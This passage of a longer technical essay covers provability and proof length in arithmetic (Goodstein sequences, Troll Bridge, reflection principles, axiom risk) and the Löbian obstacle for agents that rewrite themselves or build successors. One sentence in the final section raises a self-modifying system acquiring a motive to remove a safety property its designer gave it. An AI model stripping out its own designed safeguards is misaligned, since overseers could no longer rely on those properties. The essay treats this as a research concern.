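- If α has no immediate predecessor, H_α(n) = H_β(n), where β is the nth member of a fixed sequence that climbs towards α.

H_ω(n) is 2n, H_{ω^2}(n) is n × 2^n, and H_α soon grows far faster as α increases. Every function that is provably total in PA eventually stays below H_α for some α below ε0. The length of the Goodstein sequence starting from m grows about as fast as H_{ε0}, which outgrows every such H_α, so the length function is not provably total in PA.

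Theories weaker than PA can fail to prove that even slower-growing sequences end. Fernández-Duque and Weiermann also study a milder sequence, in which the exponents stay the same when the base changes. Starting from 4, it runs 4, 8, 9, 10, 11, never exceeds 11, and reaches 0 after 21 steps. But the lengths of these sequences grow with the starting number about as fast as the Ackermann function, which outgrows every function that PRA proves total. RCA0 and WKL0 prove no totality claims beyond those of PRA, so none of the three theories proves that all the milder sequences end, although PA does.

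Suppose an agent can release a program that takes any number m and reports the length of the Goodstein sequence from m. Releasing it is worth 10 if it halts on every input and 0 otherwise, and withholding it is worth 5. PA can't prove that the program halts on every input, so an agent that uses PA withholds it and gets 5 instead of 10. The agent loses because it has to make one decision for all inputs. If it could decide separately for each m, it would lose nothing, because PA proves that the program halts on each particular m.

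PA can fail to prove that a program always halts even when the program is fast. For example, a program might check whether its input codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, run forever if it does, and halt otherwise. This program halts quickly on every input, but PA cannot prove that it always halts, because that would amount to proving Con(PA). The function it computes is still provably total, since a simpler program also computes it, but that doesn't help an agent that has to prove that this particular program halts.

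### Recovering the missing totality claims

Adding a reflection principle to PA makes it possible to prove that all Goodstein sequences end. The principle needed is that every existence claim PA proves is true, or equivalently, that PA is Σ1-sound. Cheng notes that PA proves this principle equivalent to the claim about Goodstein sequences.

For any given m, the ordinals in the sequence all lie below some finite tower of ωs. PA has enough induction for each such tower, though not for all of them together. A simple algorithm can write out a proof that the sequence from m ends, and PA proves that this algorithm succeeds for every m. PA therefore proves "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m ends". The new axiom supplies the missing step from "PA proves it" to "it is true". An agent with this axiom can prove that every sequence ends, so it releases the program and gets 10. The axiom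 is true because PA is sound.

The stronger theory also fails to prove that some programs always halt, as does every Σ1-sound theory T whose axioms a program can recognise. A program can go through T's proofs and list the programs that T proves to halt on every input. A second program, given n, can run the nth program on that list with input n and add 1 to the output. This second program always halts, but it differs from every program on the list, so T does not prove that it always halts. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) gives a more natural example, a Goodstein process whose termination is unprovable even in ID2, a theory far stronger than PA.

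### Proofs that are too long to find

Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger theory can shorten proofs enormously. His theorem concerns a series of theories that starts with PA, then adds sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. *Speedups for elementary geometry and Presburger arithmetic* (Pakhomov 2020) gives a version that counts symbols. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of one theory in the series has a proof of k symbols in the next theory, but its shortest proof in the original theory has more than f(k) symbols.

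Gödel counted inference steps instead of symbols and gave no proof. Cavagnetto, in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, credits later proofs to Rohit Parikh, Jan Krajíček and Samuel Buss. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, shows that for some families of theorems, a fixed number of steps is enough in the stronger theory, while the number needed in the weaker one grows without limit.

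Adding a single axiom has a similar effect if we measure proofs in symbols. Let σ be any sentence, true or false, that PA does not prove. Suppose some computable f limited the saving, so that every theorem of PA with a proof of k symbols in PA + σ had a proof of at most f(k) symbols in PA. For any sentence φ, PA + σ has a short proof of "σ or φ", so we could find out whether PA proves "σ or φ" by checking all PA proofs up to the length that f allows. This would also tell us whether PA + ¬σ proves φ, because PA proves "σ or φ" exactly when PA + ¬σ proves φ. However, PA + ¬σ is consistent and contains PA, and no program can decide what such a theory proves, so f cannot exist.

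Harvey Friedman's example is the statement that for some n, whenever T1, …, Tn are rooted trees and each Tk has at most k + 10 vertices, one of the trees fits inside a later one (edges may stretch into paths). PA proves this because it is a true existence claim, but the shortest proof in PA has at least as many symbols as the value of a tower of 1,000 twos, 2^(2^(2^…)). Second-order arithmetic has a short proof, which uses Joseph Kruskal's theorem that every infinite sequence of finite trees contains a tree that fits inside a later one.

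Another example, from George Boolos, shows how much induction can save. It concerns a function f and a property D, with these premises:

- f(n, 1) = 2, f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2, and f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
- 1 has D, and if x has D, so does x + 1.

Boolos gave an inference whose premises define a function f and state that 1 has a property D and that x + 1 has D whenever x does. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. Here f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is an exponential tower of x twos. Boolos proved that any derivation of the conclusion in a standard system of first-order logic needs at least f(4, 4) symbols, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. In second-order logic, which can also quantify over properties, a proof fits on a few pages. An agent that has induction for D needs only a few lines, since D then holds of every number.

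### What long proofs cost an agent with limited time

For existence claims, these figures exaggerate the loss. If a program halts after t steps, a record of its run can serve as a PA proof that it halts, and the proof is not vastly longer than the run. So if every PA proof that a program halts is extremely long, the program must also run for an extremely long time. An agent that turns down a reward for the program's halting would not have survived long enough to receive it anyway.

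The loss is greater for claims about what will not happen. Suppose an agent must decide today whether to start a controller, and needs a proof that the controller makes no error in its first 10^100 steps. PA can prove this by simulating every step, but that would take far too long. A stronger theory might have a one-page proof. An agent that uses PA and stops searching after a day behaves as if no proof existed. Because the claim is universal, the stronger theory only has to be consistent for the claim it proves to be true.

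Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, shows that weakening induction even slightly can make some proofs far longer. The principle says that if N is large enough, then however the n-element subsets of {0, …, N − 1} are coloured with a given number of colours, some set of at least a required size has all its n-element subsets in one colour and has at least as many members as the value of its smallest member. For each fixed n and number of colours, induction for Σn−1 formulas gives a natural proof that a suitable N exists for every required size. With induction only for Σn−2 formulas, Freund finds one case for each n such that the shortest proofs soon become "ridiculously long" as n grows. The theorem holds for all sufficiently large n, and Freund allows that these may be too large to matter in practice.

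Searching in ACA0 instead of PA may shorten some proofs without adding any risk of proving a false arithmetical statement. But it doesn't help with Friedman's trees, because the proof through Kruskal's theorem needs axioms well beyond ACA0.

An agent with a stronger theory may still fail to find the short proof. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) tested automated provers for higher-order logic on Boolos's problem. The provers found the lemmas they needed only after people had suggested suitable shorthand definitions. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) automated the proof in Isabelle/HOL with one or two such definitions.

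### The agent that will not cross a safe bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a decision problem based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is, which yields 0. Crossing yields 10 unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

The agent is modal UDT with PA as its theory. It looks for proofs about the best outcomes first and stays if it finds none. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". One can argue inside PA as follows:

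1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the agent never gets as far as considering −10. It must have crossed because it found a proof that crossing yields 10 or a proof that crossing yields 0.
3. Either proof conflicts with B about what crossing yields, so PA proves that the agent does not cross. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the first half is false. The agent's first search finds this proof and the agent crosses. PA can check this, so it proves that the agent crosses as well, and is inconsistent.
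4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

PA proves that if PA proves B, then B is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves B. The agent finds no proof that crossing yields 10, because such a proof would make PA inconsistent. It therefore stays and gets 0. B is true, but only because the agent never crosses.

Adding Con(PA) to the agent's theory solves this problem. PA + Con(PA) proves that the troll does nothing, so the agent proves that crossing yields 10 and crosses. But if the troll instead checks whether PA + Con(PA) is consistent, the same argument applies, and the agent again doesn't cross. Adding another consistency axiom fails in the same way if the troll checks the resulting theory. The extra axiom is still useful when other programs in the environment use a fixed theory, as it is for PrudentBot. A related difficulty can force each successor in a line of agents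 to use a weaker theory than the agent that built it.

A troll that looks only for contradictions of up to k symbols is easier to deal with, because PA proves that this search finds nothing. The agent crosses if its search is long enough to reach that proof.

*Troll Bridge* adds a version for an agent that weighs probabilities, because it may seem reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs to avoid a bridge it cannot prove safe. The new agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It normally takes the action with the higher expected utility, but a form of the chicken rule makes it take any action to which it gives probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. By another argument from Löb's theorem, the agent is certain that crossing would end in an explosion, so it refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility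 by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would raise it by 10.

Experience may not fix the problem. Demski describes a version in which the troll punishes random crossings. The agent uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to sentences before proving or refuting them, and sometimes acts at random to learn. It might cross successfully for a long time, then find the Löb proof and stop. An agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning can still cross if it starts out confident enough.

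Readers disagreed about whether the proof-based agent makes a mistake. One said its reasoning is sane because it would cross only after proving that crossing is good, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent theory does that. Demski accepted this description but compared the agent to a chess player who rejects a winning queen sacrifice because weak players tend to sacrifice their queens. Another reader thought the agent's conditionals were right for an observer who sees it start to cross, but wrong for the agent while it decides. A third argued that the agent was merely looking for a certainty that logic does not provide.

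Stuart Armstrong objected that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no proof. Demski answered that one can adjust the troll to suit the agent. Another objection is that the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent with a limited search, which proves only finitely many sentences. Demski maintains that the argument still applies to such an agent if it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds the proof used in the argument.

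Demski does not expect such bridges to be common. They matter because every version of the problem relies on some form of the chicken rule, so the rule that protects agents from spurious proofs can also stop them from crossing. Adding axioms does not resolve this conflict, which comes from how the agent evaluates actions it does not take.

### When a missed opportunity is worse than a mistake

A suggester-verifier with a weak but sound theory never does worse than its fallback, but an unsound theory can make it do worse. Weakness is also easier to notice and repair than unsoundness. If an agent keeps taking its fallback, the designer can look for the theorem it couldn't prove and add an axiom. The agent that waits for a search to find a contradiction in PA gives no such signal, because its reward might always be about to arrive.

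These advantages matter little if the fallback is disastrous or there is no time for repairs. Suppose water is rising behind a dam. The fallback is to leave the gates shut, which makes the dam fail, a loss of 100. The agent may instead hand the gates to a control program, but only if it proves that the program answers every request. If the program gets stuck, the gates stay shut and the dam fails anyway. The agent therefore loses 100 whether it finds no proof or relies on a false one, so a stronger theory can only help.

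Refusing to act is the worse error whenever the fallback is at least as bad as anything a mistaken action could cause. If a mistake could be worse than the fallback, which error is worse depends on how likely the new axiom is to be false. Suppose the fallback leads to 100 units of damage. If the axiom is true, the program prevents all damage, but if it is false, the program opens all the gates at once and causes 10,000 units. Adding the axiom then lowers the expected damage only if it has less than a 1% chance of being false.

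## Judging a proposed new axiom

In the dam example, the decision whether to add the new axiom depended only on the probability that it was false, but false axioms also differ in the harm they do. Some produce a contradiction that a search can find, while others leave the theory consistent and mislead the agent indefinitely. A designer can often use the axiom's logical form to predict which will happen.

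### What an axiom of each form can do

Let T be a Σ1-sound theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list.

If T is Σ1-sound and the new axiom U is a true universal claim, then T + U is also Σ1-sound. If T + U proved a false existence claim E, then T would prove "either U has a counterexample or E has a witness". This is also an existence claim, because a single search can check for both. It is false, so T would not be Σ1-sound.

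If U is false, some number is a counterexample, and T proves this by calculation, so T + U is inconsistent. Checking the numbers one by one will eventually find the counterexample, but this may take longer than anyone can wait, and until then the agent may act on a bad proof.

A true existence claim adds nothing, because PA already proves it. A false one contradicts T if T proves that no witness exists. Otherwise the new theory, such as PA + ¬Con(PA), is consistent but proves a false existence claim, the axiom itself.

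Suppose a new axiom says that a program halts on every input, but the program runs forever on some input k. The new theory, T plus this axiom, then proves the false claim that the program halts on k. If T can prove that the program runs forever on k, perhaps because it returns to an earlier state, the new theory is inconsistent. But if on input k the program searches for a contradiction in T, T does not prove that the search runs forever, so the new theory is consistent even though the axiom is false. Running the program on k shows a tester only that it has not halted yet.

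Even a true totality claim can make T inconsistent if T already has a false axiom. The theory PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" is Σ1-sound, but its false axiom denies that the program W halts on every input, so adding the true claim that W always halts makes the theory inconsistent. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) show in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that any Σ1-sound theory stays Σ1-sound if we add the false axiom that it is not Σ1-sound. Adding a true totality claim is safe if T is Σ2-sound, by the argument for universal claims moved up one level.

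True Σ2 claims, such as "from some time on, the system stays stable", are as safe as true universal claims. As Łełyk and Walsh observe in a similar proof, such a claim follows from its instance for one particular number. In this example, the instance is the universal claim that the system is stable from time n on, for a particular n.

| New axiom | Effect on a Σ1-sound theory if the axiom is true | Effect if it is false |
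|---|---|---|
| Existence claim (Σ1) | None | Proves a false existence claim, and may stay consistent |
| Universal claim (Π1) | Stays Σ1-sound | Becomes inconsistent |
| Totality claim (Π2) | Stays Σ1-sound if it was Σ2-sound | Proves a false existence claim, and may stay consistent |
| Stability claim (Σ2) | Stays Σ1-sound | Anything from staying Σ1-sound to inconsistency |

### "This recursion always terminates"

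Programmers often want an axiom of this kind. It is a totality claim, so a designer who is wrong about it may never find out. Sometimes a universal claim can serve the same purpose.

One option is to add a time limit. "On every input n, the recursion stops within 2^n steps" is a universal claim, and if it is false, a finite run refutes it. Another option is to assign an ordinal to each state of the recursion, as in the proof that Goodstein sequences end. "Every step lowers the ordinal" is also a universal claim, and if all the ordinals lie below a fixed limit such as ω^ω, PA has enough induction to derive termination from it.

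Neither option works for a recursion that computes the lengths of Goodstein sequences. Suppose PA + U, where U is a true universal claim, proved that all these sequences end. That statement is equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of PA, so PA + U would also prove that PA is consistent with every true universal claim. Since U is one of its axioms, PA + U would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent, which is impossible because its axioms are all true.

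### Choice and the continuum hypothesis

The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. The continuum hypothesis states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. Neither is a sentence of arithmetic, and adding either one to ZF, which is ZFC without choice, proves no new sentences of arithmetic.

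The proof uses Gödel's constructible sets. We start with nothing and build sets in stages, one for each ordinal. Each stage contains every set that a formula can define from the sets already built. ZF proves that the constructible sets satisfy all the axioms of ZF. They also satisfy choice, because we can arrange their definitions in order and pick from each set the member whose definition comes first. The continuum hypothesis holds among them because every constructible set of natural numbers appears at a countable stage, so there are only as many such sets as there are countable ordinals, which is the smallest uncountable size.

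Every natural number is constructible, so an arithmetical sentence is true among the constructible sets exactly when it is true among all sets. Suppose ZFC and the continuum hypothesis together prove an arithmetical sentence φ. Then in any model of ZF, the constructible sets satisfy ZFC and the continuum hypothesis, so φ holds among them and therefore in the model itself. Since φ holds in every model of ZF, ZF proves φ. Choice and the continuum hypothesis are therefore conservative over ZF for arithmetic, as ACA0 is over PA.

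The argument also covers models with nonstandard numbers. *Set-theoretic absoluteness for analysts and separable C*-algebras without Choice* (2026) points out that a model of ZF in which ZF is inconsistent contains a nonstandard number that codes the supposed contradiction. The model's constructible sets include the same number.

*Absolutely Choiceless Proofs* (2014) removes the axiom of choice from proofs by the same passage to the constructible sets and back, and examines how far beyond arithmetic the method works. It does not work for "the real numbers can be well-ordered", which ZFC proves and ZF does not.

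Girard, in *Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007), concludes from Gödel's work that choice and the continuum hypothesis are no riskier than set theory itself, because if ZF is consistent, it remains consistent with both added. Consistency would not be enough for an agent that acts on existence claims. The two axioms add no risk for such an agent because of the stronger fact that adding them to ZF yields no new arithmetical theorems. *Logical Dreams* mentions this fact as a reason why set theorists who adopt a generalised continuum hypothesis might not lose much.

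The negation of the continuum hypothesis is equally harmless. Paul Cohen's method of forcing extends a countable model of ZFC to one in which the hypothesis fails, without adding natural numbers. A designer with arithmetical goals can therefore leave the hypothesis undecided.

### Consistency statements and reflection principles

If T is Σ1-sound, Con(T) is a true universal claim, so adding it keeps the theory Σ1-sound. The larger theory also proves no new Σ1 existence claims, because any it proves are true and T already proves all the true ones.

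If T is consistent but not Σ1-sound, Con(T) is true, but adding it makes the theory worse. Kogure and Kurahashi (2023), in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*, cite a theorem by Craig Smoryński that in this case T + Con(T) always proves existence claims that T does not. These new claims are all false.

To see why, suppose T is consistent but proves a false existence claim E. Gödel's self-referential device gives a sentence χ meaning "counting up from 0, we meet a witness for E before the code of a T-proof of χ". χ is an existence claim, and it is false because E has no witness.

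T does not prove χ. If it did, some number p would code the proof. T would also prove that no number up to p is a witness for E, so it would refute χ and be inconsistent.

T + Con(T), however, does prove χ. Since T proves that E has a witness, χ can fail only if a proof of χ comes before any witness. T could then verify this by calculation and refute χ while also proving it, which would contradict Con(T). The PrudentBot whose second theory became inconsistent was an extreme case of the same problem.

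Reflection principles go further than Con(T). The local reflection schema contains, for every arithmetical sentence φ, the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ". Kogure and Kurahashi cite a result by Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that adding the whole schema to a Σ1-sound theory keeps it Σ1-sound. T already proves the axiom for each φ that it proves, and for any other φ the axiom follows from the true universal claim that no number codes a T-proof of φ. Adding the schema is therefore no riskier than adding a collection of true universal claims.

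Uniform reflection covers infinitely many sentences with a single axiom. For existence claims, the axiom is that every existence claim provable in T is true. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) notes that one sentence can express this, and that the sentence is true if T is Σ1-sound. The axiom is a totality claim, like the claim that W always halts.

Uniform reflection is true for a Σ1-sound theory, but adding it to the theory can still cause a contradiction. Take T to be PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" again. T is Σ1-sound, so uniform reflection for T is true. Because T proves everything PA proves, uniform reflection for T implies that PA is Σ1-sound, which contradicts T's own axiom. Adding the local schema to T causes no contradiction, because that axiom does not specify which existence claim is provable but false.

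A designer who knows that T is Σ2-sound can safely add uniform reflection for existence claims (Σ1 sentences). More generally, if T is Σn+1-sound, adding uniform reflection for Σn sentences keeps it Σn+1-sound. The full reflection schema includes this principle for every n, and no single arithmetical sentence expresses it. If T is sound, as PA is, every instance of the schema is true, so T remains sound when the schema is added. A designer who knows only that T is Σ1-sound should use the local schema.

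### Large cardinal axioms

A large cardinal axiom states that there is a set so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. The universes in the published proof of Fermat's last theorem are a mild example. Unlike the axiom of choice, these axioms make new arithmetic statements provable. ZFC with a universe proves one such statement, Con(ZFC), because the universe is a model of ZFC.

Large cardinal axioms are not arithmetical, so the table does not show how they would fail. Let S be ZFC with a large cardinal axiom. If the axiom is wrong, S may be inconsistent, or it may be consistent but still prove false existence claims.

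A designer who needs only universal claims can avoid the second possibility by using PA + Con(S) instead of S. This theory proves every universal claim that S proves, because PA proves that if S is consistent, its universal theorems are true.

Because Con(S) is a universal claim, PA + Con(S) is Σ1-sound if Con(S) is true, even if S is not Σ1-sound. If Con(S) is false, a search through the proofs in S eventually finds the contradiction. However, PA + Con(S) may not prove every totality claim that S proves. For instance, it does not prove that all Goodstein sequences end, unless it is inconsistent.

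Set theorists also study other extensions of ZFC, and some contradict each other. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, observes that of any two extensions that arise in practice, one proves all the arithmetical theorems of the other. Walsh quotes John Steel, who writes that "there is no divergence at the arithmetic level" along any natural way we know of making theories stronger. So a designer who chooses between rival set theories is choosing how much arithmetic to accept.

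This reassurance has limits. Logicians can use self-reference to construct theories that do not fit the pattern, and nobody has precisely defined the "natural" theories that do. Theories that agree may also share an error. Set theorists looking for new axioms often favour strong ones, following Penelope Maddy's maxim "maximize interpretability strength", whereas a designer wants no more strength than the goal requires.

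### Strengthening a theory repeatedly

A designer who accepts T has reason to accept Con(T), then the consistency of T + Con(T), and so on. Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939. Let T₀ be T, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). T_ω has the axioms of all these theories, T_(ω+1) adds Con(T_ω), and the process continues through larger ordinals. If T is Σ1-sound, so is every Tₙ, because each step adds a true universal claim. T_ω is Σ1-sound too, because any proof in it uses finitely many axioms and is therefore a proof in some Tₙ.

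To write Con(T_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic, we need a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Different programs can list the same axioms but give consistency statements of different strength. Turing proved that for every true universal claim U, there is a way to describe the theories so that the progression proves U by stage ω + 1.

Walsh explains that Turing's proof hides U in an unusual description of the base theory. For instance, a program could list the axioms of PA while looking for a counterexample to U, and add 0 = 1 to the list if it finds one. Since U is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. But the statement that the listed theory is consistent implies U, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list. One must already know U to know that the program lists only PA's axioms, so Turing called the theorem "of no value" for discovering whether U is true.

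The example shows that a designer also needs to check the program that lists the axioms. If U were false, the harmless-looking axiom "the listed theory is consistent" would be false, and adding it to PA would produce an inconsistent theory.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman repeated the full uniform reflection schema instead of Con, and proved that suitable progressions reach every true arithmetical sentence. Local reflection is not enough for this, although Turing had conjectured that it was. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler proof in three steps:

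1. For any arithmetical sentence φ, one can construct a computable ordering such that ACA0 proves "φ is true if and only if this is a well-ordering".
2. Uniform reflection, repeated along the ordering and once more, proves every arithmetical instance of induction along it.
3. For arithmetical sentences, these instances are as strong over PA as the claim that the ordering is a well-ordering is over ACA0. So the progression proves φ.

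The length a progression needs depends on the complexity of the sentence to be proved. For any true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence, some ordering of length ω^n + 1 is enough, but for some true Π₂ₙ sentences, no ordering of length ω^n or less is long enough.

None of the three steps uses the truth of φ. If φ is false, the ordering has an infinite descent, and repeating reflection along it proves φ anyway. To trust the result, the designer has to know that the ordering is a well-ordering, which is as hard as knowing φ.

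With standard descriptions of ordinals, the number of times a consistency statement is added is a useful measure of strength. Lev Beklemishev starts from a theory slightly stronger than elementary function arithmetic and counts how many additions it takes to prove a given theory's universal theorems. PA takes ε0 additions, and PA + Con(PA) takes ε0 × 2. By this measure, adding Con(PA) to PA is as large a step as going from the starting theory to PA.

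Smaller steps are possible. Sy-David Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann, in *Slow Consistency*, divide PA into fragments, where fragment x allows induction only for Σx formulas. Con(PA) is equivalent to "for every x, fragment x is consistent". Slow consistency is the weaker statement

for every x, if F(x) exists, then fragment x is consistent,

where F is a computable function that grows about as fast as the lengths of Goodstein sequences. F(x) exists for every x, but PA does not prove this.

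PA does not prove slow consistency. A proof would use finitely many axioms, so some fragment k of PA would also prove slow consistency. Fragment k also proves by calculation that F(k) exists, so fragment k would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

Slow consistency also does not imply Con(PA) over PA. Friedman and colleagues construct nonstandard models in which, for some a, fragment a is consistent, fragment a + 1 is inconsistent, and F(a + 1) does not exist. If one instead uses F to limit the size of the proofs rather than the axioms, PA already proves the resulting statement.

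Slow consistency follows from Con(PA), so adopting it is no riskier than adopting Con(PA). It could appeal to someone who trusts the early fragments of PA more than the whole. Walsh doubts that it counts as a natural axiom. It is also not the smallest possible step, since Volodymyr Shavrukov and Albert Visser found a general method for constructing a theory whose strength lies between those of two others.

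### Theories that prove their own consistency

All these progressions would be unnecessary if a theory could prove its own consistency. Stephen Kleene showed how to write an axiom for this purpose: "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from T together with this sentence". If T contains PA, adding this axiom produces an inconsistent theory, by Gödel's second theorem. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2024) restates Gödel's theorem in terms of soundness. If a program can list the axioms of a sufficiently strong theory, and all the theory's universal theorems are true, then the theory can't prove that they are all true.

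Dan Willard's *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001) describes several theories weak enough to stay consistent when Kleene's axiom is added. All of them omit the axiom that any two numbers have a product. What else they omit depends on the kind of proof the consistency statement covers.

- For ordinary proofs, the theory must also do without the axiom that any two numbers have a sum. Even "every number has a successor" is too much, by a theorem that Robert Solovay communicated to Willard.
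- For a restricted kind of proof that cannot use lemmas, the theory can keep addition.

Willard's theories state facts about sums using subtraction, roughly by writing x + y = z as z − y = x. In this form, they can prove all the universal claims that PA proves, or those of any chosen consistent extension of PA. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls the theories boundary-case exceptions to Gödel's theorem and stresses that any such exception must have a built-in weakness.

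This weakness would be serious for an agent. A theory without the successor axiom does not prove that a program which adds 1 to its input always returns an answer, and it cannot prove most of the totality claims that many goals require.

Even if a designer believes a theory's proof of its own consistency, the theory might fail to be Σ1-sound, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does.

Some of Willard's theories contain a "tangibility reflection principle" as well as a consistency statement. The principle allows the step from "this theory proves φ" to φ, provided that the universal quantifiers in φ range only over numbers that are not too close to the largest the theory can reach. Existence claims have no universal quantifiers, so these theories prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ" for every existence claim φ. This is not evidence of Σ1-soundness, because a theory that proves a false φ also proves "if this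 theory proves φ, then φ", which follows from φ.

### Theories that state their own truth and their own code

An agent that can read its own source code can find out which program lists the theorems it acts on. It would be convenient for the agent's theory to include both this information and the statement that those theorems are true. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) examines whether a true theory can include both.

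Alexander adds a symbol for "this theory proves" to the language of arithmetic, and the symbol can be applied to sentences that already contain it. A theory states its own truth if it contains the axiom "if this theory proves φ, then φ" for every φ in the larger language. It states its own code if its axioms identify a particular program as the one that lists its theorems.

No true theory with a few modest further axioms can state both its own code and that everything it proves is true. One of its axioms would be "if this theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Together with the axioms about the code, this implies that a particular program never lists 0 = 1. If that program lists the theory's theorems, the theory has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the program lists something else, the axioms about the code are false.

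A true theory can include either statement if it weakens the other. Timothy Carlson proved William Reinhardt's conjecture that a true theory can state its own truth and also that some program lists its theorems, without identifying the program. Alexander had shown earlier that a true theory can state its exact code if it does not state its truth. An agent that knows its source code is closer to the second case, so its theory cannot include a general statement that its theorems are true.

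Alexander constructs two infinite families of true theories, each arranged in an ordering with no infinite descent. In the first, each theory contains the exact code of every theory in the family, including its own, and a statement that all theories below it are true. In the second, each theory contains a statement that it and all theories below it are true, but exact codes only for the theories below it. If the ordering has an infinite descent, neither arrangement is possible for theories that also contain basic facts about computable ordinals.

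## Choosing axioms for an agent that builds successors

An agent may hand its goal to a successor, either by building another agent or by rewriting its own code. The successor will act on proofs that nobody has found yet, so the original agent has to reason about everything the successor's theory might prove. Demski and colleagues say studying such agents matters for safety because designing a system with a desirable property is not enough if the system later has a motive to remove it.

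In this section, a theory T trusts a theory T′ on a sentence φ if T proves "if T′ proves φ, then φ". How much an agent can delegate depends on which theories its own theory trusts, and on which sentences.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates

Suppose parent and successor both use the theory T and follow Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's criterion. The successor then takes an action b only if T proves b → G, where G is the statement that the goal is reached. Before building the successor, the parent must prove that doing so leads to G. From the successor's code, the parent can prove that T proves b → G for any action b the successor takes. To conclude b → G itself, the parent also needs T to prove that if T proves b → G, then b → G holds.

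Löb's theorem prevents this. It applies to any theory T that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. If T trusts itself on φ, then T proves φ. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Then T + ¬φ proves that T does not prove φ.
3. T fails to prove φ exactly when T + ¬φ is consistent, and PA can verify this equivalence. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency.
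4. By Gödel's second theorem, T + ¬φ is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

A theory can therefore trust itself only on sentences it already proves. If T trusted itself on b → G for every action b, it would already prove that every action the successor could take reaches the goal. The parent could instead work out and check each of the successor's actions in advance, but then it would be doing the successor's work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

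The suggester-verifier meets the same obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares consider one that wants to rewrite itself as another suggester-verifier. It can prove that the new fallback policy is at least as good as the old one, if its model of the environment implies this. From the new code, it can also prove that the new version either takes its fallback action or has a proof that its chosen action is at least as good. It still needs to know that such proofs have true conclusions. If T could prove this about its own proofs of these inequalities, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst possible policy.

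Capping the successor's proof search avoids the obstacle in principle. For any sentence φ and any number k, T proves "if φ has a T-proof of at most k symbols, then φ". If there is such a proof, T proves φ, and if there is none, T proves that by checking every candidate. But a parent using this argument would have to carry out the successor's whole search itself. Shorter arguments may exist, but if even those need more than k symbols, a successor with cap k can approve only successors with smaller caps.

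### A stack that runs out

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the weakest theory the designer is willing to use, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the full uniform reflection schema for Tₙ. Then, for every sentence φ, Tₙ₊₁ proves "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". Fallenstein and Soares take T₀ to be ZFC and start an agent at T₇. It can rewrite itself to use T₆, then T₅, and so on, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and cannot justify another in this way.

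Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove the limit. An agent with T_ω, which combines all the finite levels, trusts every Tₙ. It can choose any n for its successor, however large, but then at most n further steps remain. Starting from a higher ordinal also allows only finitely many steps, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

Later agents in the line can also do less. If T₀ is PA, an agent with T₁ would release the program that reports the lengths of Goodstein sequences, but its successor, which has only PA, would withhold it.

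For a designer who believes that PA is sound, a very tall stack may still be good enough. The theory at level 10^100 over PA has a short description, and every level is sound if PA is. No real line of agents would go through enough levels to come near the weak theories at the bottom. The height is an arbitrary constant, like a cap on proof length. If all the goals are universal claims, the designer can add just Con(Tₙ) at each level, because PA proves that a consistent theory's universal theorems are true.

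### The waterfall

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite sequence of theories, with no last member. If the theories are numbered in the order the agents use them, an agent using Tₙ has to trust proofs in Tₙ₊₁. The obvious definition of Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every φ.

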